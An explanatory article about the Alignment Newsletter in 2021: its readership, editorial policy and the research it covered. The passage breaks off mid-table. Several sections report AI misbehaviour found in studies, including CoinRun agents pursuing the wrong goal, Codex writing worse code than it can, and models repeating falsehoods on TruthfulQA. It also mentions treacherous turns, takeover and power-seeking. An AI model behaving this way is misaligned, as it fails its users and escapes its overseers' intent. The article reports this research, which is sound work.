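# The Alignment Newsletter in 2021

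## What was the Alignment Newsletter, and how did it change in 2021?

The Alignment Newsletter was an email digest of AI alignment research. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018, while he was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and its last issue, #173, went out in July 2022. Shah read new papers and blog posts, summarised the ones he thought worth knowing about, and gave his opinion of them. After a year, he believed nearly everyone in the field was reading it.

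AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Training usually means picking something measurable, such as a game score or a person's rating of an answer, and adjusting the system until that number goes up. The number only approximates what the developers want, so a system can raise it in ways nobody wanted. A system can also learn a habit that works in training but goes wrong in a new situation. Alignment researchers worry mostly about what these problems will lead to once AI systems are more capable than the people checking them. Some expect a catastrophe by default. Others, including Shah, think a catastrophe is plausible enough to work on preventing, but not the likely outcome.

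### What an issue contained

The newsletter began as weekly notes on new alignment work that Shah wrote for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), his research group at Berkeley. He made them public because people there found them useful. In his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he recalled that the first issue, on 9 April 2018, went to himself and one test recipient. The public announcement brought in 139 subscribers before the second issue, and in July a tweet by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about his favourite newsletters brought in about 112 more. By April 2019 there were 889 subscribers, which puzzled Shah because he estimated that the whole field of AI safety could account for only 100 to 200 of them. He looked up 25 subscribers at random. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in catastrophic risk, and he could not easily find another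 five. He could rarely work out why people he did not already know had signed up.

An issue in 2021 usually opened with its highlights, the items that Shah thought alignment researchers in general should know about. Other technical work on alignment came next, sorted by topic, followed by governance, general progress in machine learning, and a list of jobs, fellowships and deadlines. Most research items had a summary, and many had an opinion underneath, labeled with its writer's name.

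An item from May 2021 shows how the summary and opinion worked together. It covered a robotics paper by Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues on why fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained system on a new task, sometimes fails. Shah's summary gives the example of a robot that passes a person on the right when we would like it to pass on the left. If we shift its path a little at a time, the path eventually runs into the person. Fine-tuning also works by small changes, to the numbers inside the network, so it tends to get stuck at the same place. The paper's remedy is to train first in a simulation with no penalty for the collision, then gradually restore the penalty. In the opinion section, Shah questioned whether a small change to the network must mean a small change to the path. He suspected that this link weakens in large networks, because if a network evaluates both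 sides and selects the right, a slight change might switch it to the left.

In 2019, Shah called the opinions "probably the key feature" of the newsletter. He argued that many papers aim to impress, and that even honest ones are written by people who believe their own idea matters, so the opinion of a researcher who wasn't involved helps outsiders put the work in context. The opinions did not always come from uninvolved researchers. In #167, the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote both the summary and a very long opinion on a paper of which he was the lead author.

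Every summary also went into a public spreadsheet. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah told readers to think of him as maintaining that spreadsheet and incidentally mailing out a list of changes each week. People who came across an interesting paper were meant to search for its title there before deciding whether to read it, and Shah himself used the spreadsheet a couple of times a week. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, recorded the issues as a podcast, and Xiaohu Zhu translated the newsletter into Mandarin.

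Each issue took Shah about 15 hours, for a total of 700 to 800 hours over the first year. He guessed he would have spent about half of that time reading and summarising papers anyway. In the summer of 2019 the newsletter slipped to once a fortnight, even though Hendrycks and Richard Ngo were already writing some of the summaries, and Shah put out a call for help. That September, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported that the newsletter had eight active summarisers, a formal application process and the option of pay for everyone who helped, and that Georg Arndt had taken over from Shah as publisher. The newsletter returned to a weekly schedule.

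Shah then changed jobs. He had begun his PhD in 2014 and joined CHAI in his fourth year, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah* profile. In July 2020 CHAI (2020) announced that he had accepted a post as a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to start after finishing the degree. In #128, published in the first half of December, he told readers that he worked at DeepMind and that the newsletter gave his personal views, not his employer's. There he also attached a conflict-of-interest notice to his opinion of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021), dated 1 January, places him on DeepMind's technical safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shah therefore wrote all of the 2021 issues as a DeepMind employee.

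### The retrospective of April 2021

Shah published a three-year retrospective on 7 April 2021, according to the *Alignment Newsletter* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He warned readers that it was less interesting than the first one because not much had changed. The newsletter was still weekly, but its readership figures had changed considerably, with rates and the number of readers moving in opposite directions.

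| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Click rate | 10 to 15% | about 4% |
| Clicks per issue | about 89 to 133 | about 98 |

Shah calculated that twice as many people were opening an issue as before. Based on his percentages, the number who clicked through to a paper stayed roughly the same.

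Shah was not too worried. People's interests drift, he wrote, and many who lose interest stop opening emails without ever unsubscribing. He had done nothing to publicise the newsletter, and he guessed that new subscribers open more of what they receive. He also gave two reasons that applied to clicks in particular. Each issue now covered fewer items that might catch a reader's eye, and the summaries explained more, so readers had less need of the original. If clicks were flat mainly because the summaries explained more, that is a sign of success, but the figures cannot separate this from plain loss of interest. The figures were also noisy. Early in the pandemic the open rate had jumped between under 20% and over 40%, with nothing in between, and Shah had no idea why.

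Shah thought his summaries had moved over the years from "advertisements" towards "explanations". An advertisement gives the problem and the result, so that a reader can decide whether to read the paper. An explanation also gives the idea that made the result possible, spells out the jargon, and adds examples, so that the reader can skip the paper and still get the insight. Shah also devoted more issues entirely to one topic, which took this shift furthest.

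Longer summaries meant fewer of them, while the amount of alignment research was growing. In 2019 Shah had worried that he would be unable to keep up, but by 2021 the problem had largely gone away because he had become more selective. His views had settled shortly after the first retrospective. In 2021 he still felt good about a conversation he had recorded in August 2019, but he doubted that in August 2019 he would have stood by what he had said a year earlier. With a fairly firm picture of the problem, he had firmer ideas of what other researchers needed to know, and he admitted that this meant choosing articles partly by how well they agreed with him. Other researchers would probably have chosen quite a different set. He wrote that the newsletter was now a worse source for an overview of the field than it used to be, though still a pretty good one.

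The contributor programme faded for the same reason. Nine people besides Shah could in theory still write for the newsletter, but more than half had stopped and the others wrote only occasionally. Shah did not regard the programme as a failure. The recruits had been easier to train than he expected, most had written a fair number of good summaries, and they had got the newsletter back to a weekly schedule. But he would have had to recruit periodically to keep the programme going, and he saw less point in that now that the newsletter was mainly about his own views. A few other people still contributed through the autumn of 2021, and others wrote two of the summaries in #170, the last issue of the year.

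Shah was as unsure as he had been in 2019 whether the newsletter did much good, and he referred readers to what he had written then. He had mainly hoped to make researchers aware of work outside their own area, but he could not tell whether that was happening, partly because he got a comment on the content only once every three or four weeks. He thought the newsletter did benefit his reputation and CHAI's, but not enough to justify the hours. People in the field kept thanking him, which persuaded him to continue.

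Shah had also considered how the newsletter could do harm. If everyone reads the same digest, they may all adopt a belief because it was in the digest, then hold it more firmly because everyone else does. In 2019 he thought the risk was small, since no single idea could stand out among so much material and only ideas he repeated often were a concern. He still endorsed that discussion in 2021. But the risk looks larger in 2021, because he had just told readers that he now covered fewer things and chose them partly for agreement with his own framework, which is how an idea comes to be repeated often.

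Shah warned readers not to treat his selection as an evaluation of anyone's work, even if they deferred to him completely. He often misjudged how important a piece of work was by his own standards; when he felt lukewarm about a paper and then talked to its authors, his opinion of it almost always went up. He also chose work based on what researchers would gain from knowing about it, rather than how much it helped the world. Steady progress on a known problem, such as learning from human feedback, might be very important and still not be worth telling other alignment researchers about.

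Shah ran a survey with the retrospective and received 66 responses, including at least one duplicate. People who worked in the field were more likely to respond than the typical reader. On a five-point scale, the newsletter as a whole scored 4.47, the regular summaries 4.27, the highlights 4.02, the opinions 3.95 and the long single-topic issues 3.88. Shah had expected the single-topic issues to do better, since readers had praised them to him unprompted, and he said he would probably write fewer of them. The opinions, his key feature of 2019, also scored lower than the summaries. I would not conclude much from that, because the gaps are small and fewer than 3% of subscribers answered.

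The written comments were more informative. People most often said that the newsletter helped them keep up with the field, especially with articles that had not appeared on the Alignment Forum, the main discussion site for alignment research. Shah had wanted this benefit most, but had also been least sure of it.

### How Shah chose what to cover

A couple of respondents asked Shah to explain his editorial policy, which he did in #149, in early May. He presented it as a description of his current practice, not a commitment.

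To be included, an article had to offer something conceptually new to the newsletter, with decent evidence that it was true, useful or worth considering. Shah would usually leave out a replication unless he had doubted the original result. He also looked for a plausible way an alignment researcher could use the knowledge. In the early days, this had led him to focus on a few subfields, above all reward learning (inferring what people want from what they do or say), and he had tried to cover most of the good work in them. Since then he had become interested in far more subfields than he could follow, so he now relied on quick guesses about how exciting a paper would be, and many good and relevant papers never got a summary. He still tried to cover almost every good new piece that was directly about alignment, so the narrowing he had described in April must have mainly affected work that was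 relevant to alignment but not directly about it.

To choose highlights, Shah asked himself a separate question: "Does it seem useful for most technical alignment researchers to read this?" He would probably not highlight a paper of practical tricks for training on human feedback, even if it were excellent and had a large effect, because many researchers do not work with systems trained this way.

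His rule was that summaries should contain only things the authors would agree with. He often let authors comment on a draft, and they were usually happy with it apart from specific nitpicks. But he also usually left out claims he thought were wrong. If such a claim was central to the article, he kept it and typically said in the opinion that he disagreed. A summary read alone could therefore make a paper seem somewhat better than it was.

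That autumn, Shah handed over part of the newsletter's coverage to Hendrycks, who had launched the ML Safety Newsletter, a monthly digest of empirical safety research for the wider machine learning community. In #167 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah urged his readers to subscribe. He wrote that he wanted to know about the papers it covered but had no time to read them all on top of his other alignment reading. He also did not work in those areas and found the papers hard to put in context, and he expected Hendrycks to do a much better job. He added that he would not link to each new issue.

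### The schedule, and how the newsletter ended

The podcast dates show when the newsletter stopped coming out every week, though an episode could appear some days after the email. The dates for #132 to #143 are estimates, made by counting back a week at a time from #145. This puts #132, the first issue of the year, at about 6 January, which fits with #128 having gone out in the first half of December.

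| Issues | Podcast dates | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| #132 to #143 | about 6 January to 24 March 2021 (estimated) | weekly |
| #144 to #151 | 2 April to 19 May | weekly |
| none | 19 May to 16 June | four-week gap |
| #152 to #165 | 16 June to 22 September | nearly weekly |
| #166 to #170 | 8 October to 8 December | five issues in two months |
| #171 | 23 January 2022 | single issue |
| #172 and #173 | 5 and 21 July 2022 | after a gap of over five months |

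By this count, the newsletter had 39 issues in 2021, 34 of them published by late September. The main slowdown came in October, six months after the retrospective.

Issue #171, in January 2022, had the usual mix of summaries, opinions and announcements. In it, Shah said he would try to summarise a new report on Eliciting Latent Knowledge the following week, but he never did, and the newsletter stopped after that issue. It still had over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to a later version of the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry.

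Shah returned in July with #172, titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!" He said he had been really busy for some months and was also "a bit tired of writing it". He did not mention his job as a cause, and the timing does not clearly point to it, since he had already been at DeepMind for months while the newsletter came out every week. The issue contained no research summaries, only a list of jobs, prizes and other notices that were still open. Shah intended to start writing again but would not promise a weekly schedule, and the description at the top of the newsletter no longer included the word "weekly".

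One more full issue followed, #173, which led with DeepMind's recent work on language models. Shah's index page on the forum LessWrong, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), ends there, with no farewell post. In 2019 he had written that it is generally bad for projects to proceed in fits and starts, and that he was treating the newsletter as a rolling three-month commitment. He stayed in the field and at the same company, and was head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind when 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, published an interview with him in June 2026.

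## Which approaches to alignment did the 2021 issues explain?

Developers often correct a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, by having people judge what it writes. This works less well once the model's knowledge exceeds theirs. Several of Shah's 2021 highlights dealt with that problem, or with ways to measure how far a capable system falls short of what people want from it. Others covered theory far removed from any working system.

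### Practising on GPT-3

In March 2021, Alignment Newsletter #141 led with *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, in which Ajeya Cotra suggested that researchers practise alignment on the large models they already had. Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy but was giving a personal view. Cotra called a model narrowly superhuman if it contained more knowledge of some subject than its users or overseers had. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had presumably absorbed a lot of medical knowledge from its training text. But it was built to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a health question might be a doctor's answer or a stranger's guess on a forum. The task was to get GPT-3 to use all its medical knowledge to help the person asking.

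Making the model bigger did not count, even if its advice improved, because that adds ability without directing it. Cotra also wanted general techniques rather than medical knowledge built in by hand, which would distinguish the work from what a company does to release a product. Some superhuman systems are poor practice for alignment. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, plays better than any person, but the rules of Go determine who won, so nobody has to work out how to judge its play.

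The closest existing example was OpenAI's work on summarising. People compared summaries, OpenAI trained a model towards the ones they preferred, and the model's summaries were better than human-written reference summaries. Cotra proposed sandwiching for subjects where the judges know less than the model. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group, such as laypeople, and worse than another, such as doctors. The laypeople try to get good medical advice from the model without expert help, and the doctors then check how well they did.

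Cotra's main argument was that every problem solved early leaves researchers more time for new ones later, such as a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Practice would also build know-how and tools, produce better AI assistants for a period when the world may be changing very fast, and improve the chances of finding or checking a full solution.

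Shah was very sympathetic to this sort of work and called it a strong baseline against which to compare other research. He still thought his own conceptual work was more important, but he would not have been surprised to be working on such a project within two years.

A commenter under *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* thought the approach would most likely fail by producing things that look good to human supervisors without being good. Someone who asks for a fusion power generator may not understand the design well enough to ask the right questions about it, let alone evaluate it. Sandwiching answers part of this objection, since doctors can catch advice that only impresses laypeople, but it cannot show whether a method will still work when no expert outperforms the model. Cotra later argued in a post that naive training strategies could well end in an AI takeover, but told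 a reader there that sandwiching still looked fairly promising.

In June, Alignment Newsletter #153 covered a post in which John Schulman of OpenAI answered an imagined sceptic. The sceptic asked why alignment research should not wait until superhuman models exist. Schulman's advocate replied that companies would meanwhile deploy products that optimise simple targets like revenue, that hard conceptual problems need an early start, and that many alignment methods were not held back by the weakness of current models. The sceptic also asked how alignment differs from ordinary product work, given that a company could have trained a summariser on human feedback for commercial reasons. Shah answered that, in practice, people focused on products did not do this. That was a fair observation in mid-2021, but training on human feedback soon became a standard step in making commercial chatbots.

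### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Alignment researchers had worried for years that a system could learn the wrong goal even if its developers rewarded exactly the right thing. The highlight of #153 was a set of experiments by Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues in which this happened. They trained agents to play simple video games using reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good results. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

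*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the final version of the paper, described variations on this. One agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze and kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), so it had learned colour rather than shape. A third agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worth nothing.

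The final version also has a formal test for telling a wrong goal from plain incompetence. It compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. The first treats the agent as pursuing some reward R and averages over the possibilities, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

The second, p_dev(τ), treats the agent as a device following a fixed rule, and averages over rules in the same way. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting and p_agt(τ) is higher than p_dev(τ) on average. Its behaviour then looks aimed at something other than what the designers rewarded.

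Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn a substitute goal when it correlates with the real one in training and is easier to learn. More varied training can separate the two. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent became far better at getting it. Shah and others repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could later find coins anywhere in it. These results are encouraging for CoinRun, but the method helps only developers who already know which two goals their training fails to separate.

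A score can also make the failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, but the baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The first agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Shah was glad that somebody had finally run these experiments, and he liked CoinRun best because it showed particularly clearly that the skills had carried over and the goal had not. The same issue covered a post in which Koch and Langosco discussed two ways to think about the problem. In the first, a trained network contains a search procedure with an explicit objective, and the danger is that this objective differs from the one used in training. The second makes no assumptions about what is inside the network and concerns only whether it might act competently towards a bad end in situations unlike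 its training. Shah strongly preferred the second, but warned readers not to count his preference as independent support, since the post's description of it came partly from his own talks and comments.

### Language models that could have done better

In July, #157 covered OpenAI's search for a similar gap between ability and behaviour in Codex, a code-writing model and precursor of the one behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The team called a model misaligned if it gives the user B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell when the user wants A.

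To test Codex, the team took 30 programming problems and wrote a solution to each with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. They then gave the model 158 problems, each preceded by three examples of either correct or subtly buggy code. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. An explicit instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

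The better results after clean examples show that Codex could write better code. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because the team assumed, without demonstrating it, that a little extra training would teach the model to recognise the instruction. The team also thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had confused the model by being unusual, since the public code on which Codex trained is full of similar mistakes.

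Shah really liked the experiment. He thought it captured what people expect of dangerous systems, which will "know" how to do what we want but will not be "motivated" to do it. A reader objected that Codex was doing exactly what OpenAI had trained it to do, which was to continue text in the most likely way, and that talk of motivation suggests a goal-directed agent. Shah replied that he had not said Codex was motivated to do anything else, and that he cared whether it solved his problem, not what it was trained for. The reader eventually agreed to call the behaviour misalignment. I think Shah was right about the word "misalignment", but the objection to "motivated" still has some merit, because a model with no motives at all would produce the same test result.

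Alignment Newsletter #165, in September, reported a failure that also seemed to get worse with size. Stephanie Lin and colleagues had built TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to lead a model to repeat common misconceptions. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences follow, GPT-3 named the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Such a question appears mostly in discussions of Asimov, so the false answer is still a reasonable prediction of the next words. Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods, because training rewards the model for imitating the text that contains them. A larger model imitates better, so it should produce more of them.

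The benchmark has 437 questions filtered to favour ones GPT-3 got wrong, and 380 written without this filter. People judged the answers, and a reply such as "no comment" counted as truthful. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, though they did better on a control set of ordinary trivia with a similar structure. The best performer, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

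Shah liked this as an example of a failure that does not go away simply because models become more capable, but he doubted that it would persist with better prompts. If the prompt made clear that the questions were about the real world, a more capable model might no longer treat them as questions about Asimov. The paper's helpful prompt had not been tested on the smaller models, so it was unclear whether larger models would still do worse when given that prompt.

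Alignment Newsletter #173 soon reported the opposite trend in DeepMind's Gopher models, the largest of which had 280 billion parameters. They became more truthful on the benchmark as they grew, which Shah found surprising. This shows that larger models need not do worse, but it doesn't show that prompting was the reason, since Gopher also had a different mix of training text from GPT-3. Another Gopher result fits his guess better. Given toxic messages from a user, larger versions wrote more toxic continuations, but when a prompt told the model to be respectful, polite and inclusive, toxicity fell slightly with size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper released that December by Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, similarly reported that simple measures such as prompting helped more as models got larger.

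Prompts did not solve the problem, though. By 2025, researchers had found that training a language model to write insecure code can make it misaligned on tasks unrelated to code, a much broader problem than the copied bugs in #157. In June 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put "Alignment is not on track" at the head of an issue of the newsletter Import AI (2026). He wrote that better alignment techniques were definitely needed before anyone could be confident about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

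### Theory without a model to test it on

Shah devoted all of #163 to finite factored sets, a theory by Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The usual methods for working out causes from data start with variables already chosen, but a learning system has to choose its own. Garrabrant wanted a theory that can compare different ways of dividing the world into variables and still infer which variables come before others.

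The theory starts with a finite set of possible outcomes and a set of basic factors, chosen so that each combination of factor values corresponds to exactly one outcome. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are independent if their histories have no factors in common. If the history of X lies inside the history of Y, then X comes before Y (or at the same time, if the histories are equal).

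The example in #163 has three bits, X, Y and Z, where Z = X xor Y. This means that Z is 1 when exactly one of X and Y is 1. The equation does not tell us which bit came last, because X = Y xor Z and Y = X xor Z are equally true. Suppose the data show that X and Y are independent, while Z is correlated with both. This happens, for instance, if X and Y are separate coin flips that each come up 1 nine times in ten. Then:

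1. X and Y have no factors in common, assuming that their independence is not a coincidence.
2. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history must be in Y's history or Z's.
3. None of them can be in Y's history, so all of them are in Z's.
4. By the same argument, all of Y's factors are in Z's history too.

So X and Y both come before Z. If X and Z had been the independent pair, Y would have come last. The method reaches this conclusion from observation, without any intervention, but it depends on the assumption in the first step. With fair coins, all three pairs are independent, and the argument would put every bit before every other, which is impossible for bits that vary. At least one of the independences must therefore be a coincidence.

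This relates to alignment because an agent and its environment can also be seen as two factors that together determine what happens, and Garrabrant was looking for a sound way to separate the two. The work did not give researchers anything they could try on GPT-3.

A theorem by Alex Turner in #153 was closer to the usual worries about AI. Suppose one action leads to a small shop and another to a supermarket, and everything in the shop can be matched with something in the supermarket. For any reward function (a rule scoring each outcome) that makes the shop the best choice, swapping the matched items gives another that makes the supermarket the best choice. So at least half of the possible reward functions favour the place with more options, and keeping options open is a form of power. Shah pointed out two major caveats: we may know that the swapped reward functions are very unlikely, and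 it was still debated whether good models of the real world contain such neat matches.

### Who should do the work

Shah had guessed in 2019 that the whole field of AI safety came to 100 or 200 people. Dan Hendrycks thought it needed thousands. In #167, he summarised *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a paper he had written with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt for the wider machine learning community. It sets out four kinds of problem:

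- making systems robust to attacks and rare events
- monitoring them for misuse and unexpected behaviour
- aligning them with human values that are hard to specify
- using machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks

Hendrycks argued that over a third of machine learning researchers should be working on safety. He wanted to attract them by offering interesting problems and making safety work prestigious, and did not expect philosophical arguments about alignment to persuade them. He also thought people who would not act on existing risks were unlikely to act on unfamiliar ones. He and his co-authors therefore left the term AGI out of their paper and mostly kept extinction in the background. He told the alignment community to stop being territorial and to welcome good researchers who do not post on its forums.

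Writing for a mainstream audience can obscure the motivation for alignment research. In 2021, Michael Cohen and colleagues published a paper on safe imitation learning. Their blog post explained that the paper was about mesa-optimisers, the alignment community's name for trained systems that pursue objectives of their own. The paper itself never uses the term, so a reader could easily miss why the research matters. If thousands of researchers join the field by working on problems presented without their motivation, some will probably choose versions that have little to do with it.

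Open Philanthropy went about it differently, by paying for work on topics it had picked. When Cotra published the case for practising on existing models, in March, the organisation was not taking applications for such projects. By the autumn it was, and #168 explained its call for proposals in four areas:

- measuring and forecasting risks
- improving human feedback, including for models that know more than their judges
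- interpretability, with a section by Chris Olah
- making AI truthful and honest

Applicants could request up to $1 million over up to two years, and the deadline was 10 January 2022. Shah liked all four directions. The two groups overlapped, since Steinhardt, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, wrote the section on measuring risks. But Hendrycks wanted to change what a profession admires, which could take many years, while a grant can fund a specific experiment within months.

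Alignment research seems to have been shorter of people than of money. Shah wrote in #153 that the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports alignment researchers, was short of high-quality applications. Many of the organisations were very small. The Alignment Research Center had two people when it released its report on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, according to Cold Takes' *AI alignment research links*. Job notices from July 2022 show the field expanding. Epoch AI and the Fund for Alignment Research were both new and hiring, Sam Bowman was recruiting for a research centre at New York University, and Shah counted 19 openings at Anthropic.

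Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that the world had about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on making AI more capable. He wrote that OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven members. His worldwide figure and Shah's are both rough and may not cover the same people, so they suggest that the field grew but don't show by how much. New groups were still forming in 2026, including Sequent, which Import AI welcomed partly because it is independent enough to raise the alarm about the leading laboratories.

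The newsletter gave much less space to governance than to technical work. Of the 39 issue titles from 2021 in Shah's index, only the title of #138 is about AI governance. Yet the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford published research that year on the failed 1946 plan for international control of nuclear weapons, the US government's legal powers over AI, China's influence on technical standards, and the opinions of machine learning researchers. Shah chose highlights for technical researchers, so governance research seldom led an issue.

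He also did not try to tell donors which organisations made good use of their money. Donors would have wanted to know that the Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2021, partly so that its founder, Allan Dafoe, could take a post at DeepMind. The Centre had about $3.5 million in cash, enough for two or three years at its current size, and was not actively asking for donations. The university had temporarily banned the Future of Humanity Institute from fundraising.

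## What did it report about looking inside neural networks, and did it cover ELK?

The experiments on CoinRun and Codex tested how systems behaved. A system can pass every such test and still misbehave later, so some alignment researchers examine the network itself to work out what it computes. The newsletter's 2021 issues several times covered mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a trained network into algorithms a person can understand. The newsletter never summarised the report on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), which dealt with the related problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check.

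### Ten neurons that detect curves

Alignment Newsletter #142, in March, led with the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up signals from the layer before, multiplied by weights set during training, and fires if the total is high enough. A neuron can excite another through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative one. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that together perform an identifiable computation.

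Distill introduced the thread as an attempt to go through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. This image classifier has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to take on. The researchers claimed that individual neurons respond to things people can recognise, that the weights between them then make sense too, and that different networks learn similar neurons and circuits. Shah considered the last claim the most speculative because the support for it was anecdotal.

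The most detailed case concerned ten neurons that seem to detect curves. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and colleagues set out to show that they really do. They first generated images that made a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and always got curves, even when they pushed the method to produce varied images. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded to them, and his labels matched its responses well. Many of the photographs that made it fire most strongly were of clocks, which could have meant it detected clocks, but the team traced its response to the curve in each image. Finally, they drew artificial curves and varied the angle and radius. Each neuron had a preferred orientation and fired less as the curve turned away from it, and colour made little difference.

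The evidence is imperfect. The neuron the team studied most closely fired in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it weakly had no obvious curve. When the team weighted the cases by how strongly the neuron fired, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. Very small changes to a drawn curve could also change the response a lot.

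The team could interpret the weights once they knew what the neurons detected. They labeled each neuron with the image that activated it most, which Shah compared to giving the variables in a program informative names. InceptionV1 builds curves in stages. Early neurons detect edges, later ones combine these into lines and small curves, and the ten curve detectors combine those. Each curve detector has positive weights from neurons that detect lines tangent to its arc at each point. The ten circuits are nearly identical apart from rotation, and so are many of the circuits that feed into them. This symmetry, called equivariance, cut the amount the researchers had to understand by a factor of about 50.

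In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested their account of a neural network's curve circuits by building an artificial copy. Chris Olah, who led the work at OpenAI, set the copy's weights without looking at the originals. According to his slides for a talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), he used a small Python program to fill in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The team showed both networks drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, and the artificial neurons responded much like the original ones.

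The natural circuit has around 50,000 parameters (numbers set during training). Shah thought that reimplementing it from scratch was a good validation of the method, and that at least the person who did it must really understand curve detectors. But the copy could not handle colours and textures as the original does. The algorithm is therefore enough to detect a drawn curve, but it leaves out something else that InceptionV1 does.

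Shah wrote that the Circuits researchers had made "pretty incredible progress" in a few years. He was especially impressed by their thoroughness, because they would convince him with three kinds of evidence and then produce three more. He noted that large language models have billions of parameters and wondered whether language has anything like the symmetry that had made the curve circuits manageable.

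The same issue covered a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. Goh and colleagues found neurons in it that respond to quite abstract ideas. One fired for photographs of Spider-Man, sketches of him, and the written word "spider". The researchers could not explain all of CLIP's abilities this way. For example, CLIP can often tell that a photograph is of San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron and no sign that it combined the concepts of California and a city.

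CLIP was also easy to mislead with text. If someone taped a note reading "iPod" to an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod. Shah objected to treating this as a stupid mistake. He suggested that CLIP might "know" it was looking at an apple with a note on it but be unable to say so when it had to complete a caption with a single label. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied with evidence that better prompts greatly reduced the problem, which supported Shah's guess.

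### Simpler networks and tests with people

Mechanistic interpretability was a small part of interpretability research. Alignment Newsletter #147 led with a post by Peter Hase and Owen Shen that summarised 70 papers on interpretability and linked to another 90. Hase and Shen saw clear progress. Researchers could identify the concepts that certain neurons represent, find the training examples behind a prediction, and generate somewhat informative explanations in plain language. But there were too many competing standards for judging a method, and it was often unclear which other methods to compare it with. Researchers in computer vision, language processing and general machine learning mostly did not cite one another, so they kept reinventing the same things. Shah thought the post was great and recommended it to anyone who likes summaries.

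The same issue covered research on whether networks divide into parts that can be studied separately. Chelsea Voss and colleagues found that when a vision network has parallel branches that cannot exchange information until later layers, the branches specialise. In the first layer of the network AlexNet, one branch tends to learn black and white patterns and the other tends to learn colours, even after retraining on different photographs. Shah found this natural, comparing it to the way an organisation puts related jobs in the same department so that departments need to communicate less.

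Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for similar groupings in networks without branches. They found more grouping than chance would produce in simple networks, but results were mixed in the convolutional networks used for images. The clearest results came after they pruned the less important connections. Zach, who summarised the paper for the newsletter, was unimpressed because pruning seemed to produce groups almost by definition. A reply under the issue pointed out that a network can be sparse without having groups, and that the pruned networks had clearer groups than the same networks with their weights shuffled.

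In May, Alignment Newsletter #151 highlighted a way to make a network easier to understand by simplifying part of it. Eric Wong, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues kept most of an image classifier unchanged but made its final layer sparse, so that it scored each class using about 20 features instead of 2,048. This lowered accuracy by about 1 to 5 percentage points.

They then tested whether people could predict what the model would do. The researchers kept the class secret, because people who were told it was "airplane" could choose the photograph of an airplane without learning anything about the model. They showed people pictures of five features that the model used to recognise the class, and asked which of three photographs the model would rate as most likely to belong to it.

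| | Ordinary final layer | Sparse final layer |
|---|---|---|
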